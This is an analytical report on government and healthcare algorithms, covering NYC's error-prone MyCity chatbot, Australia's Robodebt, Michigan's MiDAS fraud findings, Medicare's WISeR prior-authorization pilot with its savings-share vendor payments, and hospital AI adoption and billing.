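New York launched its MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. It was part of a website that Mayor Eric Adams promoted as a "one-stop shop" for city services. The technology office later expanded the chatbot to answer questions about government services in general.

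When reporters tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that stores could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It failed to state the minimum wage correctly. Business owners who followed this advice risked court cases and penalties, and workers or tenants could be harmed without ever using the chatbot.

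The city wanted to launch the chatbot quickly. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion in which a founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the tool, described the attitude of the city's small-business commissioner and his team as "How do we get to yes?" The founder said they had worked through concerns, but not in order to slow things down. On the same panel, the commissioner said that government could not risk losing people's trust even once.

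New York City left its chatbot online after the errors became public (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). The city improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal advice. The chatbot also seemed to answer a narrower range of questions. The warning made the city's position safer, but it left business owners to check the rules themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to make easier.

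The city's technology office did measure whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and it told auditors that the chatbot was consistently more than 95 percent accurate. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) points out that the office had divided the number of correct answers by the number of prompts it had recorded, rather than the number of questions people had asked. Suppose people ask 100 questions, the office records 90 of them, and the chatbot answers 86 correctly. Accuracy is then 96 percent by the office's method and 86 percent by the auditors'. For August 2025, the auditors' method gave weekly accuracy rates between 84.8 and 92.7 percent.

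The two sides also disagreed about how satisfied users were. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors called this 71 percent dissatisfaction. The technology office said that negative feedback came to about 2.25 percent of all responses, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, because people who leave ratings may be unusually annoyed, and someone who receives a confident but illegal answer may be pleased with it.

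Even a correct accuracy rate would have given wrong answers about trash collection and wages equal weight. The auditors also found that the chatbot refused a question about restaurant trash, then answered it in detail when they repeated it. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors worried that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

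Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable". He said it cost about half a million dollars and presented the closure as a way to save money, though he admitted it would do little to reduce a $12 billion budget gap. The chatbot was gone by February 4.

New York kept its chatbot for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors, while OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. The two failures are too different to compare response times fairly, and OpenAI had an older version ready to restore. But the city had no paying customers to lose, and the officials who had promised the service were still in office.

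### Who could say no

The two systems that select people for scrutiny use different cutoffs. New York's child-welfare agency selects about 3,000 of the highest-ranked cases, so a mistaken choice uses up a review that another child might have needed. Amsterdam flagged everyone above a fixed score, so mistakes could increase the number of investigations. Capping the number of cases can help an agency limit its intrusion into people's lives, even if the ranking is poor.

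Both systems fit the prediction that an agency's existing records shape what it optimizes. Their targets came from past investigations, which reflected what staff had chosen to look into and write down. Boston fits less well because, although it could use its bus records to find savings, the case for letting teenagers sleep later came from medical research. Amsterdam also collected new evidence by having investigators recheck applications before the pilot, though they were still judging what deserved investigation. The prediction seems right about where agencies start, but they can look beyond their existing records when they are willing to pay for it.

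Equal treatment carried very different weight in Amsterdam and New York. Amsterdam stopped because it couldn't rule out discrimination. New York's child-welfare agency checks whether its model performs similarly across racial groups, but kept using it after its own audit found that the training data probably contained bias. Companies must also obey discrimination laws, so that duty doesn't set public agencies apart. When the evidence is uncertain, an agency's response may depend more on who scrutinizes it than on its legal duty.

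Residents who can't take their business elsewhere have to complain instead, with mixed results. Boston parents forced the school district to back down within weeks. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients had only an advisory role, and the pilot went ahead over their objections. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. New York kept its chatbot running through two years of bad publicity and closed it only after an election.

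The child-safety model has faced much less public pressure, even though it affects some of the most serious decisions a city makes. The agency lists it in the public register but doesn't tell families or their lawyers when the model selects their case. Several of the lawyers and parents The Markup contacted had never heard of it.

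## When do public agencies' systems end up serving the budget?

Amsterdam abandoned its welfare check before it had produced any of the projected savings. Governments in Australia and Michigan went much further, using automated systems to tell people they owed money, and both stood to gain when people paid. The systems applied fixed rules to wage records and didn't use machine learning, so many definitions of AI would exclude them, but it still matters what they were designed to detect, who was harmed by their errors and who got the money. A newer American program does use AI, and it pays private companies a share of the medical spending they prevent.

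### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in that time. Employers send the tax office a total for the year. From 2015 the government compared these figures through an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt. If they didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system averaged the earnings over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the average as the person's actual pay in each fortnight.

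Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. The worker truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The system averages the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so it assumes the worker earned A$500 in each fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight. It bills the worker for 13 × A$200 = A$2,600, although the worker owes nothing.

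Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work, so the rule was least reliable for the people the scheme examined. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

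The government's 2015 budget booked savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare checks that included the scheme. Booking a saving in advance makes a program harder to stop, because a minister who ends it has to find the money somewhere else.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law on benefits, but the proposal to cabinet didn't mention that the law would need to change. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

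The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and had to repay the A$751 million it had collected. The scheme had served the budget for several years, but the commission put its net cost to the government at about A$565 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

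### Fraud penalties in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread wages evenly over a period, which for MiDAS was the weeks of a quarter. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without employee review.

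The state later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93 percent, were wrong. Where staff had taken some part in the decision, about 44 percent were still wrong. Both rates cover only people the agency accused, not everyone who claimed benefits. The agency could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000 plus interest, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds.

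The penalties went into a fund that the agency could use for its running costs. The fund's balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Employers' penalties also go into the fund, so false accusations don't explain all of the growth, but an uncontested false accusation brought in as much as a true one.

Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused. A badly designed questionnaire and a rule that treated a failure to respond as guilt would have produced many of the same errors in an agency that kept none of the money, so the record doesn't prove that officials set out to take money from innocent people. But an agency that had to pay $10,000 for every false accusation would probably have checked its first few hundred accusations more carefully.

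### Medicare hires reviewers for a share of the savings

Medicare is the American public insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each treatment. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, it pays an insurance company to cover a member's care. Private insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment, but traditional Medicare has rarely required it.

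That changed on January 1, 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS assigned each state one vendor to review requests for approval with the help of AI. A doctor can treat a patient without submitting a request, but the vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

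The stated purpose is to reduce fraud and treatments that do patients little good. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Doctors in traditional Medicare also earn more by treating more, so the old arrangement already gave them a financial reason to overtreat. Unnecessary spinal surgery can seriously harm a 78-year-old, so refusing to pay for it may be good for the patient as well as the budget.

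CMS pays WISeR vendors in an unusual way, by giving them a share of the savings. It normally has regional contractors check Medicare bills and pays them for what the reviews cost, according to a passage from the Congressional Record on congress.wiki (2026).

### What a denial earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each denied request. As a formula it is

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

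The regional benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would have spent. CMS averages what Medicare paid on bills for that treatment in the state over the previous 12 months, including other services on the same day but excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings that the regional contractors would have made anyway, and equals the share of claims for the treatment that failed their tests of medical need in 2025. The payment rate is 25 percent for every treatment and state. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the vendor's scores for accuracy, speed and similar measures.

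The benchmark differs by treatment and place, so suppose it is $1,000. In its request for applications, CMS illustrated the discount with a rate of 3 percent. With a top quality score, a denial then earns the vendor

$1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $242.50.

| What happens to the request | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|
| Vendor approves it | $0 |
| Vendor denies it and the denial stands | $242.50 |
| Vendor denies it, then approves it when the doctor resubmits within 120 days | $0 |
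| Vendor denies it, the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back any payment already made |

CMS attributes $970 in savings to the denial, of which the vendor gets $242.50 and Medicare keeps $727.50. The vendor earns nothing for approving the request but still pays for the review. Medicare's share goes back into the program's funds, not to the officials who designed the pilot.

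Suppose a denial costs the vendor $60 more than an approval, because a clinician has to read the file and the doctor may resubmit the request. Under the threshold rule, a vendor that considered only its income would deny a request if the chance of the denial standing exceeded 60 / 242.50, or about 25 percent. That chance depends on whether the patient needs the treatment, but also on whether the clinic has enough staff to contest the denial. It would therefore be more profitable to deny requests from a small practice that gives up after one refusal than from a large hospital with a billing department.

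CMS's rules forbid vendors from deciding this way, and there is no public evidence that any of them does. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that little is known about the vendors' models, including the data behind them. The models' target variables and thresholds are not public, although the payment terms are.

### The safeguards

CMS argues that its payment terms already discourage bad denials. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections, starting with the requirement that a licensed clinician review every denial. Software can approve a request without that review, which makes approval the cheaper decision. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim wherever possible.

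Human review can change many decisions. In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approves about 62 percent of requests on the first submission and 84 percent after a physician has reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures cover the same requests, physician review led to approval for 22 of every 38 that hadn't passed at first. But Michigan's 44 percent error rate shows that having a person involved isn't enough. The clinicians who review WISeR denials also work for the company that earns money from those denials.

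Doctors can also resubmit a denied request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a specialist. The vendor pays for this extra work and can earn only one payment per patient, doctor and treatment in a 120-day period. So a vendor loses money by repeatedly refusing a doctor who eventually succeeds. These rules don't protect a patient whose doctor doesn't try again.

Repayment after an appeal has a similar weakness. Medicare's appeals apply to unpaid bills, so nobody can appeal a denial until the patient has had the treatment. A doctor who thinks a denial is wrong must warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, treat the patient, submit a bill that Medicare will automatically refuse, and only then appeal. Many doctors and patients won't take that risk with an expensive implant. If the patient goes without it, there is no bill to appeal and the vendor keeps its $242.50.

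CMS audits the vendors' decisions, which could catch mistakes that nobody appeals. The direct penalty is small. A vendor earns $242.50 per denial at full quality and $218.25 with the worst possible quality score, a loss of 10 percent that it could make up with about 11 percent more denials. CMS's main deterrent is its power to withhold payment altogether or end the contract. The strength of that deterrent depends on whether CMS would remove a state's only reviewer halfway through a pilot.

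The last protection exempts reliable doctors from the system. A clinic can become exempt for a year or more if it submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and at least 90 percent are approved. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. Vendors may accept a lower approval rate but can't require a higher one. They have little financial reason to lower the threshold, since they earn nothing from denials once a clinic is exempt.

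### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. It published about 800 more on October 27, as announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). The second release included warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes the letters and the companies' replies.

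| Vendor | State | What is known about its decisions | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Health | Texas | About 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review | No letter among those released |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Denied more requests than it approved in the first three months | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denial |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Planned to approve everything until its software was ready | Online portal not working by an extended deadline |
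| Genzeon | New Jersey | No rate published | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No rate published | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Humata Health | Oklahoma | No rate published | No letter among those released |

Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. CMS, as much as the vendors, has chosen not to release denial rates. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that Humata and Cohere both referred questions about denials to the government, which collects the figures from all six companies.

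Vendors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients in pain, some crying at the bedside, while their clinics waited for a decision on spinal procedures. These comments came from a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in. A survey of three Washington hospital systems with 16 sites found that procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish now needed four to eight weeks for approval alone, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. The state's hospital association, whose members lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, collected the data, and a Democratic senator released it.

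Denial rates don't measure all of the burden on patients. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for his back injections. In February he arrived to find that he now needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later. He eventually got the injection after ten hours of driving, but his case would count as an approval, and the vendor would earn nothing from it.

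Several of these failures look more like the result of a rushed launch than of a scheme to make money. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began and revised the guide to reflect new payment terms nine days before the start. About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned that its software wasn't finished and said it would approve every request for the time being because CMS had refused to delay. A company determined to deny requests wouldn't volunteer for a period with no income. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter called its problems technical and said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews. The October release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

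The letters also support part of the government's defense, since they show officials noticing problems within weeks and threatening to withhold Innovaccer's pay. They don't establish that any patient lost necessary treatment. But delays also save Medicare money, at least for a while, because it pays nothing for an injection during the two months a patient waits for it. A vendor's main incentive to hurry is a quality score that can cut its pay by no more than 10 percent.

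### Fewer treatments, for reasons nobody yet knows

The first independent study of the pilot appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. Hannah Neprash and colleagues used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that back injections in the pilot states fell 15 percent below the level expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted treatments fell by about 20 percent. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no such drop, so the pilot probably caused the decline.

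The effect on injections fell from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the effect on the other treatments fell from 21 to 18 percent. Doctors may have learned what paperwork the vendors wanted. Or delays may have moved some injections from March to May, which would reduce use in the first quarter and raise it in the second without changing who got treated.

The study cannot show whether patients missed care they needed. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash calls this the key unanswered question. Her co-author Michael Barnett, a physician, worries that prior authorization may create a lot of work for relatively little change in who gets care.

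The decline also doesn't measure how often vendors denied requests, because a doctor who expects trouble may stop recommending a treatment. The vendor earns nothing when no request is sent, so Medicare keeps the whole $1,000 in the earlier example instead of about three-quarters of it. If most of the decline comes from discouraged doctors, the pilot could save Medicare a good deal while paying vendors very little, and neither the audits nor the appeals would cover the treatments those doctors never requested.

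### Why private insurers' rates are hard to compare

At first sight, Medicare Advantage insurers denied a much smaller share of requests. KFF, a health policy research group, counted almost 50 million prior-authorization decisions by these insurers in 2023. They denied 3.2 million of them, or 6.4 percent, in full or in part, compared with 16 percent at Cohere after review and more than half at Virtix.

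The two sets of requests are very different because CMS chose treatments for WISeR where it suspected waste, while private insurers also review scans, hospital stays and other routine care. Suppose an insurer denies 5 percent of ordinary requests and 30 percent of requests for WISeR's treatments, which make up 4 percent of all its requests. Its overall denial rate is 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 30 = 6 percent. If the same insurer took over reviews in a WISeR state and kept the same standards, it would deny 30 percent.

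Exemptions will distort the figures further. If 400 of 1,000 requests come from clinics with a 95 percent approval rate and 600 from clinics with a 60 percent rate, the vendor denies 20 from the first group and 240 from the second, or 26 percent overall. Once the first group is exempt, the vendor denies 240 of the remaining 600 requests, or 40 percent, even though it is no stricter than before.

Denial rates also depend on what is counted. WISeR vendors may deny a request because of missing documents, and the doctor may get it approved a week later. That denial would appear in a count of first decisions but not in a count of final outcomes. Doctors in the six states were also new to the process in early 2026, whereas those who deal with private insurers have had years to learn what to send. KFF's denial rate for insurers on the federal marketplace, 19 percent of in-network claims in 2023,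 covers bills for care that patients have already received, not requests for approval in advance.

In Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 percent of denials in 2023, but 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. If WISeR followed the same pattern, about 117 of every 1,000 denials would be appealed and about 96 would be overturned at least in part. Vendors would keep their payments on the other 904. Many of those denials may have been right, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case, but a low number of repayments wouldn't show that the denials were sound.

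Private insurers have an even stronger reason to refuse care than WISeR vendors do. A Medicare Advantage plan gets a roughly fixed payment for each member, so it initially keeps the full cost of a treatment it refuses, while a WISeR vendor gets a quarter. Federal rules limit this incentive by requiring the plan to spend at least 85 percent of its revenue on care and improving quality. The incentive is also limited because members can change plans, whereas a patient in traditional Medicare can't choose a different WISeR vendor without moving to another state or changing insurance.

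### Congress and the Government Accountability Office

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR effectively gave the vendors authority over certain payment decisions. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot began, a procedural finding that does not address whether the vendors decide correctly.

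Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a resolution to repeal the pilot. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up, and Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the vote followed party lines. Some Republicans have also opposed the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare.

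That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end the pilot's funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. If the pilot survives, it is due to run through 2031.

The program may also grow. CMS said at the outset that it was avoiding treatments where delay could put patients at risk. But EFF found a June 2025 planning document that discussed adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. A savings-share contract would be much more dangerous for those services. A patient with back pain who waits six weeks for an injection suffers but may be no worse off medically afterward, while the same delay can matter a great deal to someone with a fast-growing tumor.

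### Ownership and the money

Government agencies ran the systems in Australia and Michigan, but that didn't protect people from the systems' errors, which fell on those who had little money and often didn't know how to object. Michigan fits the prediction that an agency behaves more like a contractor when it keeps the money it collects, although the crude rules in its MiDAS system would have caused harm anyway.

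Robodebt comes close to refuting the earlier prediction that agencies wouldn't choose targets for revenue they didn't keep. The savings belonged to the government as a whole and the welfare agency couldn't spend them, so on a narrow reading, it had no financial reason to pursue false debts. The most likely fix is for the theory to count political credit as well as money, since ministers had promised a saving and officials had to deliver it. Amsterdam had only an internal projection, and abandoning a projection is much easier than explaining a shortfall in a published budget.

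WISeR allows a cleaner comparison because both sides are private companies. The regional contractors and the new vendors apply the same Medicare coverage rules, but CMS pays the contractors for their work and the vendors for denials that stand. If the vendors turn out to refuse more patients who meet the rules, ownership can't explain the difference.

CMS's own evidence suggests that it can reduce spending without savings-share contracts. In its request for applications, CMS described an earlier prior-authorization program for a few hospital outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment. Medicare spending on them fell about 31 percent, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, though the pandemic and other changes may explain some of the drop. Neither that program nor a similar one for non-emergency ambulance rides paid reviewers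 a share of what they refused, and an evaluation of the ambulance program found no harm to patients' access to care or its quality.

The pilot has no group of vendors that use the same technology for a fixed fee. CMS could still create one by changing the contracts in two or three of the states, then give every vendor the same test requests and have independent clinicians judge the answers. Those clinicians could also check a random sample of real denials, including cases where the doctor never resubmitted and the patient never got the treatment. In those cases, the vendor earns $242.50 from a mistaken denial, and nobody else has a reason to look for the mistake.

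## Do nonprofits use AI for different ends than companies do?

The WISeR comparison varies payment while ownership stays fixed. American general hospitals allow nearly the opposite comparison, because nonprofits, local governments and companies all run them, and the hospitals treat similar illnesses and bill many of the same insurers. If the ban on paying out a surplus changes what nonprofits want from AI, the difference should be visible in hospitals.

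### Which hospitals have AI

Private-equity firms are probably the owners with the strongest interest in profit. They buy companies with investors' money and a good deal of debt, and usually aim to sell them within several years. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) linked a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association to records of private-equity deals. It compared three groups of hospitals, adjusting for size, location, teaching status and local competition.

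| Adjusted share with AI fully in use | Private equity | Other for-profit | Nonprofit and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 33.3% | 8.8% | 32.4% |
| Clinical AI, such as diagnosis or risk prediction | 34.5% | 7.0% | 31.0% |
| Operational AI, such as billing or staffing | 3.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

(The researchers fitted a separate model for each row, on slightly different sets of hospitals, which is how the clinical figure for private equity can exceed the figure for any AI.)

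Private-equity hospitals looked much like nonprofits, and the wide gap was between two groups of for-profit hospitals. A simple profit motive wouldn't produce this pattern. None of the differences in operational AI was statistically significant. Friebel and colleagues suggest that access to capital may matter, since installing AI often costs $2.5 million to $5 million and takes 18 to 24 months to pay off.

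But the gap may be much smaller than it looks. Only 31 percent of the private-equity hospitals and 25 percent of the other for-profits answered the AI questions, compared with 58 percent of the nonprofit and government group. That left 70 private-equity hospitals and 105 other for-profits, and nine of the 105 had AI fully in use. If every hospital that didn't answer had no AI, the unadjusted rates would be about 10 percent for private equity, 2 percent for other for-profits and 20 percent for nonprofits and government.

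Hospitals in the same chain also tend to make the same choices, and the 70 private-equity hospitals belonged to only 23 health systems. When the researchers adjusted for this and for region, the 24.5-point lead over other for-profits fell to 19.6 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 42.1. In another check, they removed hospitals that private-equity firms had once owned from the comparison group, and the lead fell to 9.4 points and was no longer significant. The low rate among other for-profits therefore seems to come largely from these formerly owned hospitals, which weakens the argument that private equity brings lasting investment in AI.

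### Late starters with shorter lists

A later survey, from April to October 2025, separates nonprofit from government hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81 percent of hospitals used some AI. This is much higher than the rate in the 2024 survey, partly because Friebel and colleagues counted only fully integrated AI, excluding pilots and uses that were still expanding.

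The 2025 survey listed 16 uses of AI, from predicting which patients will deteriorate to drafting discharge summaries, and hospitals that reported at least one use averaged about nine. Among hospitals that had adopted AI, for-profits reported 4.3 fewer uses than government hospitals after adjustment. Nonprofits reported 0.15 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nonprofits were more likely than government hospitals to have adopted AI, by 8 percentage points for predictive AI and 5 for generative AI. For-profits didn't differ significantly from government hospitals in their adoption of either type.

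For-profit hospitals may have been late to adopt generative AI rather than uninterested in it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024, only 6.5 percent of for-profit hospitals used generative AI built into their record systems, compared with 41.1 percent of nonprofits and 16.9 percent of government hospitals. But 51.4 percent of for-profits planned to add it within a year, more than twice the share in either other group. The 2025 figures also count AI outside the record system, so they can't show exactly how many did so.

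An earlier study, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), addresses ends more directly because it breaks the results down by function. It used surveys from 2023 and 2024 covering 2,562 hospitals. Nonprofits were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely than government hospitals to use machine learning to predict health risks, both for patients in the hospital and for those at home. For-profits were 26 points more likely than government hospitals to use it for scheduling.

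Scheduling tools often predict which patients will miss their appointments. An empty slot earns nothing, so a clinic can raise its income by double-booking a slot when one of the patients probably won't come. If both turn up, patients have to wait. This fits the idea that companies aim AI at revenue, though Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that for-profit hospitals have more trouble finding and keeping staff. Billing is more directly linked to revenue than scheduling, but neither nonprofit nor for-profit hospitals differed significantly from government hospitals in their use of AI for billing.

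### What a checked box leaves out

These surveys record what hospitals use AI for, but they give little information about how anyone tuned it. The 2025 questionnaire's example of AI in billing is "propensity to pay", a prediction of whether a patient will pay the bill. Two hospitals' models might both give a patient a 20 percent chance of paying $3,000. The hospitals would check the same box even if the first sent the patient an application for financial aid and the second demanded a deposit before scheduling the operation.

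The clinical uses have the same problem. "Identify high-risk outpatients" describes the task of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but the phrase would fit equally well whether the model predicted spending, illness or the benefit from extra care. If a nonprofit ranked patients by cost and a company ranked them by illness, the reverse of the usual expectation, both would still give the same survey answer.

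Both clinical and operational AI can serve a hospital's mission or its finances. A tool that reads scans may find more patients who need profitable surgery, and one that fills appointment slots may shorten patients' waits. Friebel and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospitals bought by private equity selectively added robotic surgery and digital mammography, which are both clinical and profitable. They suggest that investors may be investing in clinical AI for the same reason.

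### The software supplier and the chain

Most hospitals keep patient records in software from one of a few vendors, the largest of which is Epic, and these vendors increasingly include AI in their products. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use both predictive and generative AI. Hospitals in a chain were 24 points more likely to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. These differences were much larger than the gap between nonprofit and government hospitals.

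A hospital may therefore have a sepsis predictor mainly because its record vendor offered one. Hospitals that used AI from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than other hospitals. For-profit hospitals with predictive AI were 26 percentage points less likely than government hospitals to get it from their record vendor. For-profit hospitals with generative AI were 34 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think mostly means adapting commercial models.

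The researchers adjusted for vendors and chains only in broad categories when they estimated that for-profits had 4.3 fewer uses. Their model compares Epic with all other vendors combined and does not distinguish one chain from another. If a company with a hundred hospitals rejects a tool at its headquarters, the survey can record that one decision as a hundred hospitals without the tool.

Adjusting for the record-system vendor can also hide an effect of ownership. If nonprofits choose Epic because they care more about clinical features, and Epic then supplies them with clinical AI, holding the vendor fixed would remove part of the difference that ownership caused. A study that followed hospitals through a change of owner, while they kept the same record system and insurers, would be much more informative than another one-time survey.

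### Who bills more?

Billing shows hospitals' aims more clearly because the money is easier to trace. For many hospital stays, an insurer pays a set price based on the patient's diagnosis, and a second diagnosis such as anemia can move the stay into a higher-paying category. Hospitals now use AI "scribes" that listen to conversations with patients and draft the notes, along with coding software that searches records for diagnoses to bill.

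Vendors first sold AI scribes as relief for overworked doctors. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes how the sales pitch has shifted toward revenue, with examples from organizations under different types of ownership. At Riverside Health, a nonprofit in Virginia, the units that measure doctors' billable work rose 11 percent, according to its vendor. The number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 at Texas Oncology, a physician-owned practice.

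The most careful of these studies comes from a public institution. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California San Francisco who took up an AI scribe with 867 who didn't. Relative to the others, doctors with a scribe billed an extra 1.81 units of work a week after taking it up, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which accounts for some of the increase. Revenue rose even though the university had set no productivity target for users. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors were recording work they had previously left out or "upcoding", billing for a more serious illness or more complex visit than the patient had.

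Insurers suspect hospitals of upcoding. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis of hospital claims for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers that pay these bills. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 percent in early 2022 to 59.8 percent in early 2025 at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others.

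At hospitals where anemia diagnoses after delivery grew by more than 30 percent, the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

Some of the growth could be legitimate catching up, since the fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, and mild anemia may need only iron. But they finished well above the others, which rose only from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an aging population, but aging does not explain well why anemia tripled among women giving birth. The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker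 than the evidence that coding changed, because Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing and vendors' announcements.

A newer analysis by the same association estimated that AI coding tools cost its members $942 million over two years. Vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). An official of the association conceded that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

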